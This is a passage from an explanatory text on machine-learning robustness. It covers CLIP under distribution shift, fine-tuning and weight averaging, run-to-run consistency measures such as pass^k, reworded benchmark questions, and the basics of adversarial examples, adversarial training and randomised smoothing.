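But CLIP read handwritten digits with only 88% accuracy, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI attributed this to CLIP generalising poorly to images its training data did not cover. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP with standard ImageNet models on a wider set of robustness tests and found that CLIP generally did no better than they did, except on natural shifts.

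### Why CLIP did better

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, the mix of images in it, the use of text in training, the use of captions at test time, and the loss function.

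To test the role of text, researchers collected the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs and their text, and a conventional classifier on the same photographs with only their class labels. The CLIP model was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet models of similar accuracy. However, its accuracy on ImageNet was at most 31.5%, so this experiment alone provides little evidence about strong models.

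A second experiment used about 15 million captioned photographs from another collection. Fang and colleagues trained a network on the images alone, then labelled images by searching their captions for the names of ImageNet classes. The resulting network performed about as well as one trained with CLIP on the same collection, even though the procedure needed no language model. The amount of data was also unlikely to explain the effective robustness, since earlier experiments had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

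Fang and colleagues concluded that the mix of training images explained nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Text helped indirectly, because developers could collect varied images from the web without paying people to label them.

CLIP may do well on ImageNet-R because varied photographs teach a model to recognise objects in forms it has never seen. Or the web may contain so many drawings and paintings that ImageNet-R is familiar to CLIP, though new to a model trained on ImageNet. In an earlier experiment, CLIP still did well after close copies of the test images were removed from its training data, but millions of other drawings and paintings remained.

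Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole category of renditions from training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, and used most of these to train classifiers that could sort the rest of their collection of about 200 million. At least 7.9% of the collection were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and tested them on several sets of photographs and renditions.

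| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Replacing some photographs with renditions, as in the second row, is enough on its own to nearly double accuracy on renditions, and it hardly changes accuracy on photographs. The random sample is less informative because it also contains many ambiguous images, such as collages, which the set of photographs leaves out, so a difference in accuracy between the two could have more than one cause.

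Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new styles as largely an illusion. That seems right for drawings, although the model trained only on photographs still classified 22% of renditions correctly with hundreds of classes to choose from, so it had learned something that carried over. On shifted photographs, such as those in ObjectNet, its effective robustness matched that of CLIP models trained on ordinary web data. Training on varied photographs therefore helped with new photographs, as Fang and colleagues' conclusion would suggest, but much less with drawings.

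The largest training set in this experiment was about a seventh the size of CLIP's. The relative loss from removing renditions was about the same for sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so it probably persists at larger scales, but that is an extrapolation.

A company that wants to classify drawings may not care whether CLIP learned to do so from other drawings. But if the company's images are of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data, a high score on ImageNet-R is weak evidence that CLIP will classify them accurately.

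### How fine-tuning erodes the gain

Fine-tuning a foundation model for a particular task can remove much of its robustness. When Radford and colleagues trained a new final layer for CLIP on ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they compared with about three years of progress in the field. However, its average accuracy under natural shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

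Fine-tuning all of a pretrained model's parameters can make it less accurate on shifted data than training only its final layer, called the head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared these two methods, known as full fine-tuning and linear probing, on pretrained image models across ten datasets. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on the original distribution (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted data (59% against 66%).

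A very small model shows how this can happen. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one that Kumar and colleagues analyse.) The model receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines them into one feature:

feature = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, output = v · feature.

Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1. The right answer for the new task is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the pretrained feature is ideal and the head v only needs to change from 1 to 2. But x₂ is 0 in every fine-tuning example.

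Linear probing can only change v. It raises v to 2, and the model is then right for all inputs, including those with a nonzero x₂. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together. If it takes small steps, both rise at the same rate until their product is 2, which happens when each is about 1.41. The value of b₂ does not change, because x₂ is always 0 and has no effect on the training error. The output is now

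1.41 · (1.41x₁ + x₂) ≈ 2x₁ + 1.41x₂.

This fits every fine-tuning example perfectly but gives the wrong answer whenever x₂ isn't 0. Fine-tuning has adjusted the feature for the kind of input it saw and left the rest unchanged, so the two parts are no longer consistent with each other. Kumar and colleagues call this "feature distortion". They prove that it can occur in two-layer linear networks and that stopping training early does not solve it.

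Their remedy is linear probing followed by fine-tuning of the whole network. In the small model, v would already be 2 when fine-tuning began, so there would be no error left to correct and b₁ would stay at 1. On the ten datasets, this procedure beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on the original data and 10 points on the shifted data. However, full fine-tuning alone did better than linear probing alone on shifted data when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

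Feature distortion can't fully explain the loss of robustness, though, because Radford and colleagues' model lost some even when they trained only its final layer. That layer may have learned to rely on features that are useful in ImageNet but not elsewhere, a possibility they raised but did not settle.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to get back much of what fine-tuning loses. They take the average of the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for the original parameters and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new model has parameters

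θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. They recommend 0.5 unless there is a reason to choose another value. The resulting model is the same size as the original and costs no more to run.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| New final layer only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of original and fully fine-tuned parameters | 86.8% | 76.9% |

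The averaged model has the highest accuracy in both columns. But fine-tuning widened the gap between the columns from 2.9 points to 17.6, and averaging narrowed it to 9.9, which restores only part of the original consistency.

It is surprising that averaging works, because averaging the parameters of two networks trained from different random starting points usually produces a network no better than an untrained one. Here, the fine-tuned model started from the original one, and accuracy stays high for every weighted average of the two. Wortsman and colleagues could explain more in the simpler case where only the final layer changes, and averaging the parameters is therefore the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The fine-tuned model tends to give more decisive outputs on ImageNet, and the original model tends to do so on most shifted data, so the model better suited to an image usually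 has more influence on the answer.

They also found that developers who choose fine-tuning settings by test accuracy can miss large differences in accuracy on shifted data. Two learning rates (which control how far the parameters move at each training step) gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. This is another case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

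Researchers disagree somewhat about how much robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP's advantage was "almost entirely gone" once it had trained on all of ImageNet. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) examined models from the open-source OpenCLIP project and found that they lost some effective robustness after fine-tuning but kept a significant part. It is worth measuring a model's robustness before and after adapting it.

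### What counts as new to a model trained on the web

The results on drawings raise a problem with the term "out-of-distribution". A sketch is clearly outside the training distribution of a classifier trained on ImageNet. But if a model was trained on much of the web, most things a researcher might test could be in its training data, and developers of the leading models usually don't disclose those data. Wortsman and colleagues avoided the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" for this reason. CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet, so calling ImageNet "in-distribution" would have been imprecise, and they called it the reference distribution instead.

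Effective robustness has the same difficulty. The line comes from models trained on ImageNet, so CLIP's height above it measures how differently CLIP behaves from those models. It doesn't show that CLIP can handle images unlike its own training data.

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose a different definition of "out-of-distribution" for models that take both images and text. They argue that new categories are a poor basis for a test because a model trained on the web has no fixed list of categories. Instead, they count an object as out-of-distribution if training probably taught the model little about it in that form or context. The object might have little to do with the picture's main subject, such as something small in the background, or it might be a familiar object with an unusual shape or appearance.

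To find such objects, Lin and colleagues use models similar to CLIP to score how well each object's name matches its image. A low or oddly ranked score suggests a weak link between the two. Objects that several models flag go into a "hard" group, and those on which the models disagree go into a "simple" group. People then check the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, 18,000 of them hard, along with further questions that test counting and reasoning. They tested ten vision-language models and found a notable drop in performance, even though the benchmark uses familiar categories.

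This method works without access to a model's training data, but the way items are selected partly determines the result. Lin and colleagues chose items that some models had trouble with, an approach similar to ImageNet-A's, so other models would be expected to have trouble too. They offer other evidence that the items are unfamiliar, including very little overlap with the training data of open models. But a half-hidden cup at the edge of a photograph may be hard to recognise because little of it is visible, however many half-hidden cups the model has trained on. The benchmark is probably better evidence of what is difficult for current models than of what is new to them.

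Another response is to build a small model whose training data are completely known. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 25 million parameters on simple stories written by another AI system. The stories should contain practically no typing errors, so such errors are new to this model, as they could never be to a chatbot. They studied the model's internal state with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the state into many components, of which only a few are active at a time. When every word had a typing error, nearly 30% more components were active than for clean text. The number of active components rose steadily with the share of misspelled words, so it could be used to measure how far a text is from the training data.

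Suresh and colleagues also put typing errors into MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With errors in only 5% of words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although its written reasoning mostly suggested that it had detected the errors. More components also became active in Llama. But these models had certainly seen many typing errors in training, because the web is full of them. The experiment therefore shows that the models are sensitive to typing errors, as they can be to rewording, but not that the errors were outside their training distribution.

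Mayilvahanan and colleagues' approach falls between these two. They filtered a large web collection and trained new models on it, so they could be fairly sure that drawings were new to a model of realistic design. The approach is expensive because researchers have to train every model themselves, and nobody outside a leading developer can do this with its largest models.

### New hospitals and new cameras

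The pattern of accuracy on the line does not always hold for specialised images. Miller and colleagues studied Camelyon17, a dataset of small tissue patches from patients with breast cancer, where the task is to detect whether a patch contains a tumour. The training images come from some hospitals and the shifted test images from another hospital, which stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

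A hospital could not have used these models' original scores to tell the good ones from the useless ones. Effective robustness would not help either, because there is no clear trend line to measure it from. Neither averaging over ten training runs per model nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation. Heavier data augmentation, which means varying the training images more, reduced it substantially but did not eliminate it.

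These networks were fairly conventional, and today's pathology models pretrain on far more tissue images. But de Jong and colleagues found that such models still encode which medical centre an image came from, so they could learn to use this as a shortcut, as the pneumonia networks did.

Wildlife cameras pose a similar problem. Conservationists fix them in one place to photograph passing animals, so each camera has its own background, angle and lighting. In a dataset called iWildCam, the shifted test uses cameras that contributed nothing to the training data. Models that had pretrained on ImageNet fell on a different line from models that had not, and the line fitted both groups less well than in most of Miller and colleagues' other experiments. It accounted for 88% of the variation among pretrained models and only 54% among the rest. (For ImageNetV2, the figure was above 99%.)

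Broad pretraining alone is also not enough for accuracy under natural shifts. Wortsman and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP got less than 30% accuracy on shifted wildlife photographs and on shifted satellite images. Both tasks need fine-tuning, which can make a model less robust. Averaging the parameters of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models raised accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 6.2 points on the wildlife photographs and 3.5 points on the satellite images, and lowered accuracy on the original data by at most 0.3 points.

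### Change over time

A model can also become less accurate even when it is used in the same place, because the world changes after its training data end. Miller and colleagues tested this with satellite images. Models trained on images from 2002 to 2013 classified buildings and land use in images from 2016 to 2018, and were scored on the region of the world where they did worst. Across 162 models, accuracy on the earlier images accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on the later ones. So a developer choosing a model in 2013 could have chosen well from the scores available then, but would have needed later images to find out how accurate it would be.

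Some changes over time, known as concept shift, alter the right answers as well as the inputs. Tamang and colleagues give the example of models that predict electricity demand from the time of use, temperature and humidity. These models fail when the climate changes or people adopt renewable energy. Once many homes have solar panels, for instance, a hot afternoon may no longer bring the same demand on the grid.

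Both kinds of change affect language models after their training cutoff, the date when their training data end. A question about a law passed after the cutoff is new to the model. A question about who leads a country may be familiar, but the answer the model learned may be out of date. This second problem can be harder to notice because the question looks normal. Giving the model a search tool can help with both, but its accuracy then depends on whether it searches and what the search returns.

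Testing a model only on examples from before its training cutoff can make it look more accurate than it will be in use. Some of those examples may also have been in its training data. Testing on examples from after the cutoff avoids both problems for a while, but developers have to keep adding newer examples as long as people use the model.

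## Repeated runs and reworded questions

Even when the data hasn't changed, a model may get a question wrong that it answered correctly a minute earlier, or fail on a reworded version that needs the same reasoning. Most benchmarks can't reveal either problem, because they ask each question in only one wording and often count only one attempt.

### Why the same question can get two answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. Usually the software samples, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities, so two runs can differ from the first word. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer.

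Models often give different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different texts when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

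The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch size. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

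Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, requests that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the new method. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, had adopted the method. But as *DiFR* (2025) notes, the results are guaranteed to match only while the model, the software and the processor stay the same, and real services often vary them.

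Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The two texts differed from that word on. They tested four small models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always taking the most probable token. One model, which reasons at length before answering, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in its accuracy on a maths contest. That is about three problems, because the contest has only 30. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed almost all of the variation.

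Repeated runs can produce identical text even when the model came close to writing something else. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) recommends comparing token probabilities across runs, since these can change while the text stays the same.

Rewording a question has a more direct effect, because the model receives different tokens and computes different probabilities from the start. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, cite research in which changing the letter case or swapping a separator drastically changed models' outputs. A person would treat such versions as the same question, but nothing in a language model guarantees that it will. It may also have trained on one version many times and never on the other. And some changes make a task harder without altering its logic, such as larger numbers in a sum. (None of this requires an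 opponent who picks the wording to cause an error, which is a separate problem.)

### Measuring consistency

Suppose a model has the same chance p of answering a question correctly on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed is pass^k = p^k. If p is 0.9, pass@4 is 0.9999 and pass^4 is 0.66. Pass@k suits work that someone can check, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests, because one good attempt is enough. Pass^k is more suitable when every answer is used without being checked.

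Nobody knows p, so researchers run the model n times and count the c right answers. They then work out what would have happened with k of those runs, chosen at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is 0 if b is larger than a. The estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction in the first formula is the share of groups of k runs that contain no right answers, and the fraction in the second is the share that contain only right answers. For example, if a model gets five of six runs right, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and 5 of them leave out the wrong one. Its pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33, and its pass@4 is 1. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead gives 0.48, and this method overestimates pass^k on average.

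If a model always gives the same answer, c is either 0 or n, and the two measures are equal. Removing the randomness would therefore eliminate the difference between them without making the model more accurate.

### A test made of easy questions

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark built around these measures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 prompts that most people should find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

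The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill. The variants can change more than the wording. In one family, every picture contains words in coloured letters, but the four questions are about different parts of each word: the second letter, the third letter, the vowels and the second consonant. Images appear in 79 families, and the other 57 are text only.

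Kelly and colleagues gave each candidate question to five models four times and kept it only if at least one run failed. The task also had to be simple to explain and require no expertise, and a failure had to look absurd. Each variant then had to produce an error in at least one of seven models. This left 315 families, and four people tried each original question without AI, calculators or web search. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had answered correctly, and another 115 because of faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer.

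People answered 80.3% of the 315 original questions correctly, and 90.8% of the 136 that remained after filtering. The second figure is partly due to the filter, which guaranteed at least 75%. Each person made one attempt and nobody tried the variants, so there is no human consistency score to compare with the models'.

Every model answered each prompt six times, without tools. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 estimates for the four prompts in a family. It estimates the chance that 16 attempts, four at each prompt, all succeed.

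| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
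| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The first five rows show the five best models. They get 96% to 98% on one attempt, but only 80.5% to 92.4% when all 16 attempts have to succeed. All 18 models score above 98% if one success in 16 is enough. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability. That seems generous, because a model can score above 98% on the one-in-16 measure by answering just one of the four questions in each family.

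### Where the errors fall

GPT-6.2 Astra is right on 97.8% of single attempts. If it were equally likely to make an error on any attempt, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be 0.978^16, or about 0.70. The measured value is 0.924, so its errors must be bunched together rather than spread evenly across attempts.

The model's errors cluster mostly within single prompts. If its errors were independent, it would get all four attempts right on about 91% of prompts (0.978^4), but it does so on 97.5%. It gets at least one of the four right on 97.9%, so its results vary on very few prompts. It gets about 2% of prompts wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right every time.

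The failed prompts could also be clustered in the same families. If failures were independent, a family would pass with a probability of 0.975^4, or about 0.90. If they filled whole families, the probability would be 0.975. The measured 0.924 is much closer to 0.90, so failing one prompt is only weak evidence that the model will fail the other three. For this model, the gap between 97.8% and 92.4% therefore comes mostly from a few specific questions it can't answer, and hardly at all from unsteady behaviour.

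Weaker models are less consistent across repeated attempts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gets at least one of four attempts right on 83.6% of prompts but all four right on only 52.6%. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from prompts where its results varied.

Different models often fail on the same variant in a family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three variants produced 11 wrong answers in total. The same accident of wording is unlikely to have confused all 15 models, so the variant is probably harder for current models in general, although the researchers had checked that its logic matched that of the others.

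Images caused most of the errors. About 73% of wrong answers were errors of perception, such as misjudging a position or direction in an image (31%) or miscounting objects (23%). An AI judge assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate, but a second judge from another company put the share of perception errors at 72%. The nine best models had family scores of 83% to 97% on text-only prompts and 64% to 89% on prompts with images.

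Letting a model reason for longer helps much more with text than with images. Between low and high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance of at least one right answer in four attempts was 97.9% at both low and very high effort, while the chance of four right answers rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. Longer reasoning apparently made it more consistent on prompts it could already answer, without helping on those it always failed. Some models gained nothing overall, such as Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest.

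Different questions are hard for people and for models. People did worst on maths and symbol tasks (76%) and best on vision (84%), while the models averaged 98% on maths and symbol tasks and 83% on vision. The human figures cover all 315 original questions and the models' only the final 136, so only the order of the categories is comparable, not the percentages. Even among the final questions, the models did no better on those that all four people got right than on those that one person missed. Users who rely on their own sense of difficulty are therefore likely to trust a model too much with pictures.

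### The effect of choosing questions that models fail

None of these figures is an error rate for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that earlier models had got wrong. ImageNet-A has the same problem. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after the collection was complete, so the researchers could not have picked prompts to favour or disadvantage them. But new models tend to share weaknesses with older ones, so the selection may still raise their error rates.

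The filter also affects which kinds of error appear. If every model on the panel gets a question wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 runs (four by each of five models) is about 18%, so the researchers would probably have discarded that question. A question that one of the models always gets wrong was certain to pass this step. The benchmark therefore underrepresents questions that models rarely get wrong, and these occasional errors may make up a larger share of all errors in ordinary use than they do here. Comparisons between low and high effort are more reliable, because each model answered the same prompts at both settings.

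### Altered versions of familiar questions

Earlier studies tested whether models do well on benchmarks because they have seen the questions before. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths questions, and used templates to make 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same solution steps. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of new ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

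Accuracy also varied between sets of new versions. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst of the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart. Luck alone could produce a gap of about that size. A model with an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and across 50 sets the extremes could easily be 12 points apart. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) soon called for more careful statistics in such work.

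In the best-known result, adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than really reasoning.

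Later work has weakened this conclusion. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the open models on the new names and numbers, using a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Accuracy changed significantly for only eight, although with 100 original problems the test could have missed small drops in the other twelve. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after correcting for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight. Patterns learned from training data were the best explanation they found for only two models. Another model, Llama 3 8B, often returned nothing when the worked examples in its prompt had an unfamiliar layout.

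*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) looked at the irrelevant remarks. Apple had not released its versions, so the researchers had one AI model write 945 new ones. A second model judged only 117 of them clearly irrelevant. One rejected remark was that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, which leaves two prices to choose from. With the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study, but with the 117 clear cases it fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. This held for two newer models and for GPT-4o, which was in the original study, so better models can't fully explain the smaller drop. The AI judge might have called some remarks ambiguous just because they would have misled it, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero with a more lenient judge that kept about three times as many remarks.

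Results on medical exam questions were more worrying. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. All six models did worse on the altered questions. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% accuracy and OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%. The other four lost 26 to 38 points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell to 43%.

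Both versions describe the same patient, but the task is slightly different. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to rule out every other option, whereas in the original it only had to pick the best one. People might also do worse on the altered questions, but the study did not test any. The models it tested are also old now. Still, the weakness would matter in a clinic whatever its cause, because a real patient's condition may not be among those a doctor is considering.

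### Recall and slips

These failures may occur because the model recalls the answer to a familiar version of the question and misses the detail that has changed. They may also be occasional errors on a task the model can do. If the model is relying on recall, it should make the same mistake on every run, and its wrong answer should be correct for the familiar version. Occasional errors should appear in some runs but not others, and more careful reasoning should make them rarer.

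Current models show some evidence of recall, but it accounts for a small part of their errors. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. The two unexplained cases that Długosz and colleagues found among older models are also consistent with recall. The medical results could be due to recall or to the harder format.

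The evidence for slips is stronger, especially in small models. Their answers vary more between runs, and extra reasoning often makes them much more consistent. Of 132 errors in carrying out a simple text procedure, 111 came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different answer.

In most of the errors that the best models still make on the Google DeepMind benchmark, the model misreads the same picture every time, so neither explanation fits. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer should remove many slips, which matters most for agents that have to get many steps right in a row. But it can't correct a mistake that the model makes on every run, and someone who sees the same answer six times may mistake the agreement for evidence that it is right.

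## Inputs chosen to cause errors

The errors in the previous section happened by accident. When someone is trying to cause errors, a model's reliability depends on the worst input they can find, and that varies with who they are and what they can do.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker knows about the model, what they can change and what they want. A claim that a model resists attack means little unless it specifies a threat model.

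*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes several levels of knowledge an attacker can have about a model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, as anyone who downloads an open model does, and can calculate how each part of an input affects the output. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may include the model's probabilities or just its final answer.

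Opponents control different parts of a model's input in different settings. A spammer controls the whole message, while someone who emails a company's AI assistant controls the email but not what the user asks the assistant to do with it. Opponents also have different goals. One may be satisfied with any wrong answer, while another needs the model to send a particular file to a particular address.

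The opponent's resources also matter, including computing power and the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues assume the opponent has plenty of computing power, as security researchers usually do. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the way that good encryption is if an opponent can break it by running a cluster of ordinary processors for a day.

### Why tiny changes add up

In the best-studied threat model for images, the opponent can change every pixel, but only by an amount too small to alter what the picture shows. These small changes can be enough to fool a classifier, and a linear classifier is simple enough to show why.

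Suppose that an image consists of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + c.

It answers "dog" if the score s(x) is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Now let the opponent change each number by up to r. Changing x₁ by r moves the score by r·|a₁| at most, and the same goes for every other number, so the total change in the score is at most

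r · (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

The score can shift by at most the size of the change allowed in each number, multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights. The opponent can reach this limit by moving each number in whichever direction pushes the score the wrong way.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so n is 3,072. In this example, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05 (invented values), and r is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one colour value moves the score by less than 0.002. But the absolute weights add up to 153.6, so changing all the values can move the score by about 4.8. If a picture of a dog had a score of 3, this can lower it to about −1.8, and the classifier then labels the picture "cat".

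Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If each number moves up or down by r at random, the score typically changes by about 0.09. With equal weights, the worst change is √n times as large as a typical random one, or 55 times for this picture and 388 times for one of 224 by 224 pixels. A classifier can therefore do well on noisy images and still be easy to attack.

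For inputs very close to a given image, neural networks often behave almost linearly, so many small changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in the output. This probably explains much of their vulnerability to adversarial inputs, although researchers have proposed other causes.

### Adversarial training

The most common defence is to train the model on altered inputs. Write θ for the model's parameters, δ for the change to an input, and ‖δ‖∞ for the largest change to any single number. Adversarial training looks for

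min_θ E_P[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ r} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

This is the worst-case formula for a transport ball, with the limit applied to each pixel value.

For the linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. The opponent's best change moves the score towards the wrong side by r times the sum of the absolute weights, so training favours classifiers whose scores are large compared with that sum. Neural networks have no such formula, so training alternates between searching for a harmful change to each image in a batch, usually through several small changes that each increase the loss, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images.

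The search slows training because, with ten search steps per image, each weight update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one. The search can also miss the worst change, so a low training loss does not prove that the model is safe. The model learns to resist the kind of change it trained on, which may not help if an attacker rotates the picture or shifts its colours.

### A guarantee from random noise

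Randomised smoothing is a way to prove robustness. The developer runs an existing classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, and let p be the probability that the classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change to the image shorter than

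R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts. The proof works because altering the image only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the centre moves by a distance d, the old and new clouds still overlap, and p can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This stays above one half for as long as d is less than R, so the same answer still wins.

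For example, if σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is 0.64. The developer has to estimate p by running the classifier, and this estimate limits the radius they can guarantee. If the classifier gives the same answer for 1,000 noisy copies of one picture, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. More noise gives a larger radius, but only if the classifier can still recognise what is in the picture.

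The guarantees also cover only small changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) guaranteed correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images against any change with a Euclidean length below 0.5, however an attacker chooses it, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

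### How RobustBench checked the claims

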